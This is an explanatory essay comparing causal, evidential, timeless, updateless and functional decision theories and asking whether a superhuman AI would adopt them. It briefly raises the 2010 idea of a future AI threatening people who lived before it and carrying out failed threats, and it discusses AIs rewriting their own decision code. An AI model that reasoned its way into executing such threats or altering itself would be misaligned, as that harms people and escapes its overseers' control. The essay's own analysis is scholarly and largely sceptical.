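# Whether a superhuman intelligence would adopt timeless decision theory or a similar policy, and what depends on it

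## What are timeless and functional decision theory?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the mind of someone who predicted the choice years earlier. Functional decision theory (FDT), from 2017, is its successor. Many people outside the field first meet these theories through an argument posted online in 2010, which held that a future AI could threaten people who lived before it existed. The argument depends on the AI reasoning in roughly this unusual way.

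### Expected utility, and two readings of it

Almost every theory in this field starts from expected utility. An agent values an act by multiplying how good each possible outcome is by how probable it is given the act, then adding up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total. For example, a ticket with a 10% chance of $500 is worth $50 (dollars stand in for utility here and below).

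The disagreement is about the words "given the act". In evidential decision theory (EDT), they refer to ordinary conditional probability, which is how probable an outcome is once the agent learns that it has done the act. The agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had done. In causal decision theory (CDT), they refer to an intervention that changes the act, lets the effects follow, and holds everything else fixed. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, an EDT agent maximizes E(V | a), the expectation of value V conditional on act a, while a CDT agent maximizes E(V | do(a)). CDT is the academic standard, as Soares and Fallenstein noted in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

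The two readings usually agree, but they differ when an act is correlated with something it does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and then she left. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

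For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So it takes one box. For a CDT agent the prediction is over and nothing it does now can reach it. Call p the probability that the opaque box is already full:

- One box: p × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

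Whatever p is, taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this argument too, so she leaves the opaque box empty for nearly every CDT agent, and they typically go home with $1,000. Defenders of CDT accept those payouts but say the predictor has set up a game that rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she responds only to the choice she expects, not to how the agent arrives at it.

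CDT and EDT also disagree in cases without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical, deterministic programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that the other is its exact copy, and they cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to its copy cooperating, and calculates that cooperating is worth 2p while defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the value of p, so the agent defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and both get 1. An EDT agent recognizes that its cooperation would be conclusive evidence of its copy's, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy in place of the prediction.

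Such cases can arise without perfect copies or perfect predictors. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who matches the agent's move only 90% of the time. Cooperating with that opponent has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while defecting has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time. Their example of an imperfect predictor is a team of programmers who know an AI's inner workings well enough to predict, nine times in ten, whether it will cooperate with them. Philosophers call choices in which someone else's act depends on a prediction or a copy of the chooser Newcomb-like problems.

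### Choosing the output of a computation

An EDT agent does well in both cases, but Yudkowsky wanted an alternative because evidential reasoning goes wrong in other cases (the usual example is the smoking lesion, discussed below). He wanted to keep the causal theorist's question, "what would happen if I did this?", but change what the agent imagines would be different if it acted that way.

Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) uses the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. An observer knows the full physical starting state of each but has not worked out the answer. By the standard rules for causal diagrams, nothing is left that could connect the two displays, so the observer should learn nothing about one by reading the other. Yet anybody who reads 56,088 on Mars expects 56,088 on Venus, because both displays show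 the answer to the same calculation. Yudkowsky concludes that a proper diagram of the world needs a node for the result of the computation, with both displays depending on it as effects depend on a cause.

An agent's choice is the result of a computation too, so a TDT agent represents the output of its own decision procedure as a node in its causal model. To evaluate an act, it sets that node to the act and traces the effects on everything that depends on it, including its own body, any copies of it, and any prediction based on an accurate model of it. In *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky says that the agent should act as if it controlled its computation's output wherever that computation is run or simulated. He gave a longer account the following year in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which also treats the decision as the output of an abstract computational process.

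FDT states this idea more carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Logical dependence is a plainer name for this. In their account, causal dependence is a special case. For example, what a clerk copies down from a calculator depends on the sum as well as on the machine. A coincidence does not count as dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

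Set side by side and slightly simplified, the two rules look like this, where x is whatever the agent has observed:

- CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(act = a), x).
- FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)).

The first difference is in what the "do" operator changes, which is a physical event for the CDT agent and the output of the agent's decision function for the FDT agent. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction therefore changes along with the FDT agent's act. Its expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and against its copy it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. EDT gives the same numbers, but the FDT agent reaches them by asking what would follow from changing the function's output. It cooperates with its copy even though it cares only about its own payoff.

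FDT does not require backward causation, and Yudkowsky and Soares are explicit that an FDT agent can hold ordinary beliefs about physics. When the agent imagines its procedure giving a different answer, it also imagines any accurate forecast of that answer changing to match. They compare holding the forecast fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336.

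An FDT agent is nearly certain that it will take one box, and hence 99% certain that the box is full. It still leaves the other $1,000, because to evaluate taking both boxes it has to suppose that its own procedure returns "both", and in that case the predictor foresaw this and the box is probably empty. But a fixed function has only one output on a given input, so the agent is supposing something logically impossible, which is a real difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for reasoning about such impossibilities. They assume that the agent already has a correct diagram of what depends on what, and whether anyone can supply one is a question about the soundness of the theory.

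### Where FDT and EDT part

FDT and EDT have recommended the same acts so far, but they differ on the smoking lesion, a problem that goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In the problem's imaginary world, a lesion causes cancer and smoking does not. The lesion also makes people love smoking. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

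Suppose the agent believes that smokers have the lesion and abstainers do not. The EDT agent then calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. It abstains, giving up something it enjoys for good news about a lesion it already either has or lacks. The CDT agent smokes because smoking adds $1,000 and does not change its chance of cancer.

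An FDT agent also smokes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem worked out what the agent's procedure would return, but the lesion doesn't depend on that procedure. When the agent imagines its procedure returning "smoke" instead of "abstain", the chance of cancer therefore stays the same. An agent following FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one, a combination that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 no rational agent could consistently have.

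The example is weaker evidence against EDT than its fame suggests. In a well-known defence of EDT, Ellery Eells argues that a smoker can notice the craving before deciding. Once the agent knows about the craving, smoking adds no further bad news, so an EDT agent can smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the problem badly confused. They argue that it only works if the agent is ignorant of its own desires, and that if everyone in the population used EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. They discuss it for its historical importance and advise philosophers to drop it.

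Their replacement does not depend on the agent's ignorance of herself. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent who receives it reasons that paying would mean no termites and refusing would mean termites, so she pays. But an agent who would pay loses $1,000,000 if there are termites (no letter comes) and $1,000 if there are none, while an agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000 if there are termites and nothing otherwise. If the chance of termites is t, being a payer costs an extra (1 − t) × $1,000 on average and does not make termites any less likely. CDT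 and FDT agents both refuse. Self-knowledge solved the EDT agent's problem in the smoking case but does not solve it here, which makes the letter a much better reason to distinguish FDT from EDT.

### What to do with an observation

The newer theories include a second idea, which people often confuse with the first. It concerns how the agent treats what it has already seen.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. A CDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent does the same, because it can already see the money and its choice is no longer evidence about whether the large box is full. The predictor foresees this, so agents of either kind almost never see the large box full.

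An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 where it is because of the second difference between the two formulas above. In the CDT formula, the agent holds the observation x fixed. In the FDT formula, x is inside the "do", where it specifies which output the agent is choosing (here, the output for "I see a full box") without ruling out the worlds in which the box is empty. The agent therefore evaluates each possible answer across both the worlds where the box is full and those where it is empty. If its answer to a full box is "take one", the predictor gets this right 99% of the time and the agent receives $1,000,000. In the other 1%, the agent finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, for an expected total of $990,010. If its answer is "take both", it receives $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs and $1,000 in the rest, for an expected total of $11,000.

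Many philosophers find this hard to accept. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) argues that taking both boxes is rational here because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, though he grants that nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed a purer test called counterfactual mugging, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. In the version that Yudkowsky discussed in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. She explains all of this to the agent, says that the coin came up heads, and asks for the money.

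After the toss, paying loses the agent $1,000 and refusing loses nothing. The agent could have received the $1,000,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. Before the toss, being an agent who pays is worth half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500, while being one who refuses is worth $0. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay when the predictor asks, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

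To pay, an agent has to use the beliefs it held before observing anything to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It then does what the policy requires in its actual situation. This is called updatelessness, a slightly misleading name because an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Wei Dai, who introduced the approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), gives the example of an AI that must state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red. The urn starts with five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without being replaced. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is also what an agent that updates on each draw would say. The two approaches differ only when what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would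 do in another.

### Which theory contains which idea

An agent can adopt either idea without the other. A causal theorist could choose whole policies and would still defect against the copy, because that game involves no observations, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An agent could also respect logical dependence while treating its observations as settled, which is close to what TDT was.

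In July 2009, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a consistent agent should pay in counterfactual mugging, but wrote that he had no general theory that implied this, because by the time the predictor asks, the agent knows that the coin fell heads. He wanted a way for the agent to decide as if it did not know this, but could describe it only informally. A month later, in *Ingredients*, he still listed open problems in TDT and remarked that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with their updateless theory. The matter was still somewhat unclear in November 2010, when a reply in the LessWrong thread *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* called TDT underspecified on the point and reported that Nesov believed one could set it up by hand to pay. Others doubted it.

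In that same July post, however, Yudkowsky counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT already handled. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and takes him to town only if she can read in his face that he will pay her once they arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, so TDT apparently gives the "updateless" answer there. The calculator diagram suggests that this is because the rescue depends on the man's decision procedure. When he imagines the procedure returning "don't pay", the rescue changes too, although he has already seen it happen. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's decision, so it stays heads whatever choice the agent imagines making. That is why counterfactual mugging exposes the missing idea, while the transparent boxes may not.

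Dai's theory, which soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), had both ideas from the start. He posted it on 13 August 2009, in part because Yudkowsky had not yet published his own. Dai describes an AI's decision algorithm as a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. The world is a larger program that calls S. The choice of output changes how every program runs that calls S or contains a logical equivalent of it, such as an accurate prediction of S. S returns the output with the best expected results across all the world-programs it cares about, including those that X appears to rule out. It weights each program by how much it cared about that program at the outset.

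Dai works through counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes, $100 against $10,000, for an AI that starts with $100. If it outputs "pay" on "heads", it ends with $0 in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both, so it pays.

This first version chose an output for one input at a time. A later version, which McAllister formalized in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best one, and then follows it. This helps when copies of an agent have to act differently. For example, two copies in rooms numbered 1 and 2 might win a prize only if one says "left" and the other "right". They win if they both follow the mapping "left in room 1, right in room 2", but a copy that considers only its own room has no particular reason to prefer either word.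 Soares and Fallenstein name policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two insights behind UDT, and credit the second to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

FDT also has both. Its published equation chooses single acts but never conditions on the observation, as the transparent boxes showed. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses policies. In counterfactual mugging, the published equation gives an expected value of $499,500 for paying and $0 for refusing.

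| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | Treatment of observations | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its physical act | Holds them fixed | Refuses |
| EDT | What it learns about its act | Holds them fixed | Refuses |
| TDT (2009–2010) | The output of its decision computation | Holds them fixed, unless they depend on that output | No general rule for paying |
| UDT (2009) | Its output for the input it received | Does not update | Pays |
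| UDT (later version) | Its whole policy | Does not update | Pays |
| FDT (2017) | The output of its decision function, or in the preferred version its policy | Does not update | Pays |

People now often use "logical decision theories" as an umbrella term for TDT, UDT and FDT, and LessWrong's reference page *Timeless Decision Theory* describes TDT as replaced by FDT. Treating the theories as interchangeable is harmless for most purposes, but less so for threats. When an agent decides whether to carry out a threat that has already failed, the failure is a settled fact. TDT as Yudkowsky first described it may differ from UDT and FDT in whether the agent treats that fact as settled. The 2010 argument drew on discussions in which both kinds of theory were current, and the word "timeless" alone is not enough to identify which kind of agent the argument requires.

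## Why would a more capable agent adopt such a theory?

People who expect a superhuman AI to follow a logical decision theory (TDT, UDT or FDT) give four reasons: agents that follow such a theory end up richer, an agent that can rewrite itself would settle on one, competition would eliminate agents without one, and an agent better than humans at philosophy would see that one is correct. These arguments have different premises, so one can fail even if the others hold. Some also support much less than the whole of FDT.

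### Payoffs when someone predicts the agent

The argument from performance is easiest to see in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a man dying in the desert only if she expects him to pay her in town. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, death in the desert costs him the equivalent of $1,000,000, the driver wants $1,000, and she reads his intentions correctly 99% of the time. Once in town, a CDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing and keeps the money. An EDT agent does the same, because it already knows that it has survived. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. For an FDT agent, the driver's reading varies with the answer its procedure returns:

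- Pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990.
- Don't pay: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

So the agent pays, and the driver usually takes it to town. With these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as her predictions of whether the agent will pay are right slightly more than half the time.

We need two more premises to make a forecast about AI. One is that the AI will often deal with others who can predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares think so, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. The other is that the AI acquires its decision procedure early enough to affect the predictions, since a man who becomes willing to pay only after he reaches town gains nothing by it.

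Philosophers call the general argument "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question that someone who took one box in Newcomb's problem might ask someone who took both. Causal theorists answer that some problems reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such problems can be constructed. They imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those people who follow "alphabetical decision theory" and so take whichever act comes first in the alphabet. That reward is no reason to adopt the theory. But we already know that alphabetical decision theory is bad, because it does badly almost everywhere else, while causal theorists and their opponents disagree about whether taking one box is irrational in the first place.

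It is harder to say what "richer" measures. Schwarz makes this point about a defence of the same argument for EDT. If we count a rule as successful when it has the highest expected payoff at the time of decision, and calculate that payoff with ordinary conditional probabilities, we have assumed EDT in order to argue for it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2019 essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that the claim shifts between acts, agents and decision procedures. In town, keeping the money leaves a man $1,000 richer than paying would, even though men who are disposed to pay do far better on average than men who are not.

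In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that authors often claim one theory performs better than another without defining performance. He proposes measuring it by how people would fare if a theory were enforced across a whole population, perhaps through education. By that measure, how well a theory performs in Newcomb's problem depends on how much changing people's theory would change the predictions about them. He shows that, under certain assumptions, a new theory of his own is optimal.

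One can forecast whether a more capable agent would adopt such a theory without settling much of this dispute. A causal theorist may call the hitchhiker who pays irrational and still agree that such people survive more often. If an AI or its designer cares about survival, that is enough to make the disposition to pay attractive. But it does not suffice to make FDT attractive, because an agent can acquire the same disposition in other ways. For example, a CDT agent that could sign an enforceable contract in the desert would also get a ride.

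CDT looks worst in a case that *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he survives only if Death goes to the other city. He values survival at $1,000. Death has already chosen a city by predicting perfectly where the man will be, but he cannot predict a truly random coin, and a stranger offers the man one for $1. Using the coin to pick his city would raise the man's chance of living from zero to one half.

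A CDT agent turns the coin down because it treats Death's location as fixed, with some probability q that he is in Damascus. Staying there is worth $1,000 × (1 − q) and leaving is worth $1,000 × q, so one of them is always worth at least $500, which is more than the $499 the coin is worth. The agent declines the coin while fully believing that it is about to die. This choice is hard to excuse as bad luck with an unfair predictor. EDT agents buy the coin, as FDT agents do, so the case counts against CDT but doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

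### Which problems count

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT performs best only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. This excludes problems in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take both boxes in some other problem.

Any claim of this kind needs a restriction like this. The LessWrong thread *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, along with the obvious reply that one can imagine the same happening to believers in any theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post defending FDT, presents two mirror-image problems. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor rewards agents who would take both boxes in the original problem, so a CDT agent gets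 $1,001,000 and an FDT agent gets $1,000. In "Newcomb's Apology", she rewards agents who would take one box, and the amounts are swapped. The post argues that such pairs cancel out, so the choice between theories should depend on the fair problems.

The restriction partly begs the question. A commenter on the same post suggests another definition of fairness, under which Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor penalizes whoever takes the causally most useful act. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between acts and theories because an agent can choose what it does even if it can't choose which theory it runs. But they cannot yet make the distinction precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, yet the FDT agent is always punished and agents with other theories may not be.

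Convergence depends on the mix of problems an AI will actually meet, and the unfair ones are not guaranteed to cancel out. For example, a developer could test its models for this style of reasoning and retrain those that showed it. That would be a fairly ordinary thing to do, but it would be an unfair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition because it penalizes a theory directly.

### Rewriting oneself

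The argument from reflective stability concerns an agent that can edit its own code and so can replace the decision theory it started with. If the agent keeps making changes as long as its current theory recommends them, and this process ends, its final theory will be one that does not recommend its own replacement.

CDT does recommend a replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent that can bind itself in advance. It commits to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if it can do so before the prediction, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It sees no reason to commit to not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the commitment wouldn't affect the lesion. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to stop being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if it advises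 its followers to abandon it as soon as possible. They report that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems.

This stability is weaker support than it seems, because an agent that would keep a theory once it had it might never adopt it in the first place. An agent that follows alphabetical decision theory, offered a choice between "keep my code" and "rewrite my code", will keep its code because "keep" comes first alphabetically. A CDT agent turns itself into a son-of-CDT agent rather than an FDT agent, and son-of-CDT still treats predictions made before the rewrite as beyond its influence.

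Selecting whole policies removes an agent's usual motive to rewrite itself. An agent that updates as it goes can foresee that its later self will do something it would now want to prevent, as the hitchhiker does when he foresees that he will refuse to pay once he reaches town. An agent that selects a policy chooses what it will do in town by the same standard it uses in the desert. Its later self then carries out that policy, so the agent has no need to rewrite itself to prevent a different choice.

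In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn this idea into theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. Their simplest result is for UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a complete policy. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, which is again a fairness assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For any policy that includes a rewrite, there is another in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and later freely chooses whatever the rewrite would have forced it to do. The two policies look identical from outside, so they have the same payoff.

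Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with UDT 1.1. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, so it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot foresee. But no feasible agent could work out all those responses in a single computation.

UDT 1.0, which works out one response at a time, is more realistic but can get stuck on a worse outcome. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second round. It wins $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one too. Such an agent has good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. A second theorem therefore assumes that these traps do not arise, and the authors admit that the result relies too heavily on this assumption.

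In a third theorem, a UDT 1.0 agent reasons about its own decision rule without knowing in advance what it will choose. The theorem requires a severe limit on rewriting, in which each rewrite can change only one response and cannot trigger another rewrite. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. The paper compares this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it.

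These theorems show, under strong assumptions, that an updateless agent has no positive reason to stop being updateless. They do not show that any other agent would become updateless. They also concern only one of the two ideas in FDT. The agent in Demski and colleagues' theorems compares policies using ordinary conditional expectations, as an EDT agent compares acts, so the theorems do not rely on FDT's way of imagining a different output.

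The theorems also leave out the time that thinking takes, which is a problem for any real agent, however capable. An agent that has not yet worked out the consequences of its beliefs starts with nearly arbitrary opinions, so it is doubtful that it should commit permanently to whatever policy looks best at that point. Demski and colleagues have conjectures about how to solve this problem but no theorem.

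### Competition between agents

FDT agents might spread even if no agent chose to become one. This could happen if agents with different theories compete, can partly tell how the others make decisions, and get copied when they succeed. FDT agents can cooperate with their copies, and they give blackmailers less reason to threaten them.

An FDT agent is hard to exploit through blackmail only if the blackmailer predicts extremely well, a qualification that supporters often omit. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. Since publication would hurt the blackmailer too, she starts the program only if she predicts payment. An agent that always pays loses $1,000. An agent that always refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever she wrongly expects it to pay. Refusal is therefore the better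 policy only if she makes that mistake less than 0.1% of the time, and an FDT agent facing a less accurate blackmailer pays.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated the competition with 10,000 agents in three equal groups: FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors, who stood in for CDT agents. Random pairs played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time.

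With these numbers, FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. Their expected score in the first generation is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. In each generation, Topper copied 1% of the agents (favouring high scorers), removed 1% (favouring low scorers), and reassigned 0.1% to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate in this run and in six others with random payoffs.

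The result depends heavily on the signal's accuracy. At 60% or below, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they always defected and spread at the same rate as CDT agents. They began to win at around 65%. Starting numbers also matter. When CDT agents began with a majority of about nine to one, FDT agents took over only if Topper allowed mutation. Without it, the ratio barely changed. Even with mutation, FDT agents began to cooperate with one another only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then, they spread because mutation reassigns agents at random, which moves more agents out of the majority than into it, and their decision theory gave them no advantage.

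Some of FDT's success also comes from what the model leaves out. No agent can imitate the FDT signal and then defect, though doing so would score very well. The CDT agents cannot sign contracts, build a reputation or rewrite themselves. The model has no EDT agents, which can also cooperate with opponents who resemble them. A simple rule such as "cooperate with anyone who looks like me, and otherwise defect" would have scored as well as FDT here. The model is therefore decent evidence that selection can favour cooperation among agents who recognize each other, but poor evidence about which decision theory those agents would use.

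A more theoretical paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), illustrates the same problem. It concerns embedded agents, which are part of the world they try to predict. Such an agent can notice that others work as it does and treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, which allows forms of cooperation that standard game theory rules out. The paper defends this reasoning as rational, but the reasoning is close to EDT.

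### Better philosophy

Humans usually change their minds about decision theory by thinking about cases and arguments, as they would with any other philosophical question, rather than by using their current theory to choose a new one. An AI that did this better than humans might find the right theory and adopt it, whatever theory it started with. That would avoid the problem with son-of-CDT, since the agent's original theory would no longer determine which one it ended up with.

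This would lead to FDT or something similar only if there is a right theory, it is of that kind, and an agent that discovers it then acts on it. All three conditions are doubtful. If MacAskill's distinctions are sound, CDT could be the right account of which act is rational while something like FDT is the better procedure to build into a machine, so "the right theory" could mean either one.

Today's specialists do not offer much support either. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, academic decision theorists do not take FDT very seriously, unlike many people in the online rationalist community. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks the account is wrong. He refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. A superhuman philosopher might well disagree with them all, but we cannot use its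 conclusion as evidence before we know what it is.

Even an AI that firmly concluded FDT was correct might not act on it. Many people who accept that sunk costs are irrelevant still sit through bad films because they paid for the ticket. Likewise, an AI could write an excellent defence of FDT while its own choices came from a process that the defence didn't affect. Even if it could install the theory in itself, it would still need a reason to prefer the theory it had judged correct to the one its current way of choosing recommends.

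### From capability to a decision structure

All four arguments rely only on an AI's capability to reach a specific conclusion about how it makes decisions. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines an older argument of the same kind. In that argument, an agent whose preferences break certain rules will accept a series of trades that is guaranteed to leave it worse off. A highly capable AI would not let itself be exploited like this, so it would follow the rules, and any agent that follows them behaves as if it maximized expected utility. Bales rejects the argument at three points. He sets aside the debate between EDT and CDT, so the application to FDT below extends his case, but each objection carries over fairly directly.

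His first objection is that one of the rules, continuity, lacks the necessary support. An agent breaks it if, for example, it would pay a penny to avoid any risk of a particular disaster, however tiny. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. The case for FDT has a similar gap. The hitchhiker problem shows that an agent does better if it pays, but a contract or a reputation can make it pay without FDT.

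Bales also doubts that a capable AI would avoid every possible form of exploitation. Company boards operate under fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can leave a board preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Presumably the flaw seldom does them much harm. A weakness is harmless if nobody can exploit it, and real exploiters mostly rely on force, fraud or better information, which consistent preferences don't protect against. Removing the weakness would also take effort that developers could have spent making the AI better at something else, and calculating expected utility over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. FDT looks at least as difficult to implement, since an FDT agent must also work out what depends on its own procedure, and nobody has a general method for that.

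Finally, Bales points out that the conclusion is empty without some limit on what the agent might value. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back seems irrational, but may have wanted each item at exactly that moment. In the same way, a CDT agent that values keeping its word at more than $1,000 will pay the driver, so an observer could easily mistake it for an FDT agent.

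Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the effort to make AI capable will push it towards being harder to exploit, mainly in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. A similar claim about decision theory seems plausible. A superhuman AI would probably learn to cooperate with its copies and to keep bargains with anyone able to read its intentions, because it would face such situations constantly and lose by handling them badly. The same pressure would affect its behaviour much less in rare cases, such as when people formed expectations of it before it existed and it must decide whether to carry out a policy towards them that sets back its own goals.

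## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

A CDT agent that can edit its own code has good reason to stop using CDT. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would adopt the hybrid known as son-of-CDT rather than FDT. If it adopted FDT instead, it would hardly matter which of the two theories an AI started with.

### Two chances to rewrite

Their main example gives one agent two opportunities to change itself:

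- At t = 1, the agent may rewrite its own code.
- At t = 2, someone makes an exact copy of it.
- At t = 3, the agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves.
- At t = 4, the two play one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs are the same as before, so each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

At t = 1 the copy does not exist yet, so any change the agent makes to its own code will cause the copy to have that change too. If the agent leaves itself alone, both will defect at t = 4 and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and the agent will get 2. This is an ordinary causal benefit, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

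If the agent misses this opportunity, it can no longer affect what the copy does, because by t = 3 the copy is a separate machine. The agent therefore treats the probability that the copy will rewrite itself to cooperate as fixed. As in the ordinary game against a copy, defecting looks better by 1 whatever that probability is, so the agent declines the rewrite. The copy does the same calculation and also declines, and each gets 1. Both know that they run the same program and so must make the same choice, but they cannot use that knowledge under CDT.

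The agent has the same preferences at t = 1 and t = 3, but at t = 3 it holds more of the world fixed when it imagines acting differently. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of imagining alternatives its "optimization target", and they say that CDT's target drifts over time. An agent at t = 1 can foresee this drift and wants to prevent it, so it rewrites itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best by the causal standards of t = 1.

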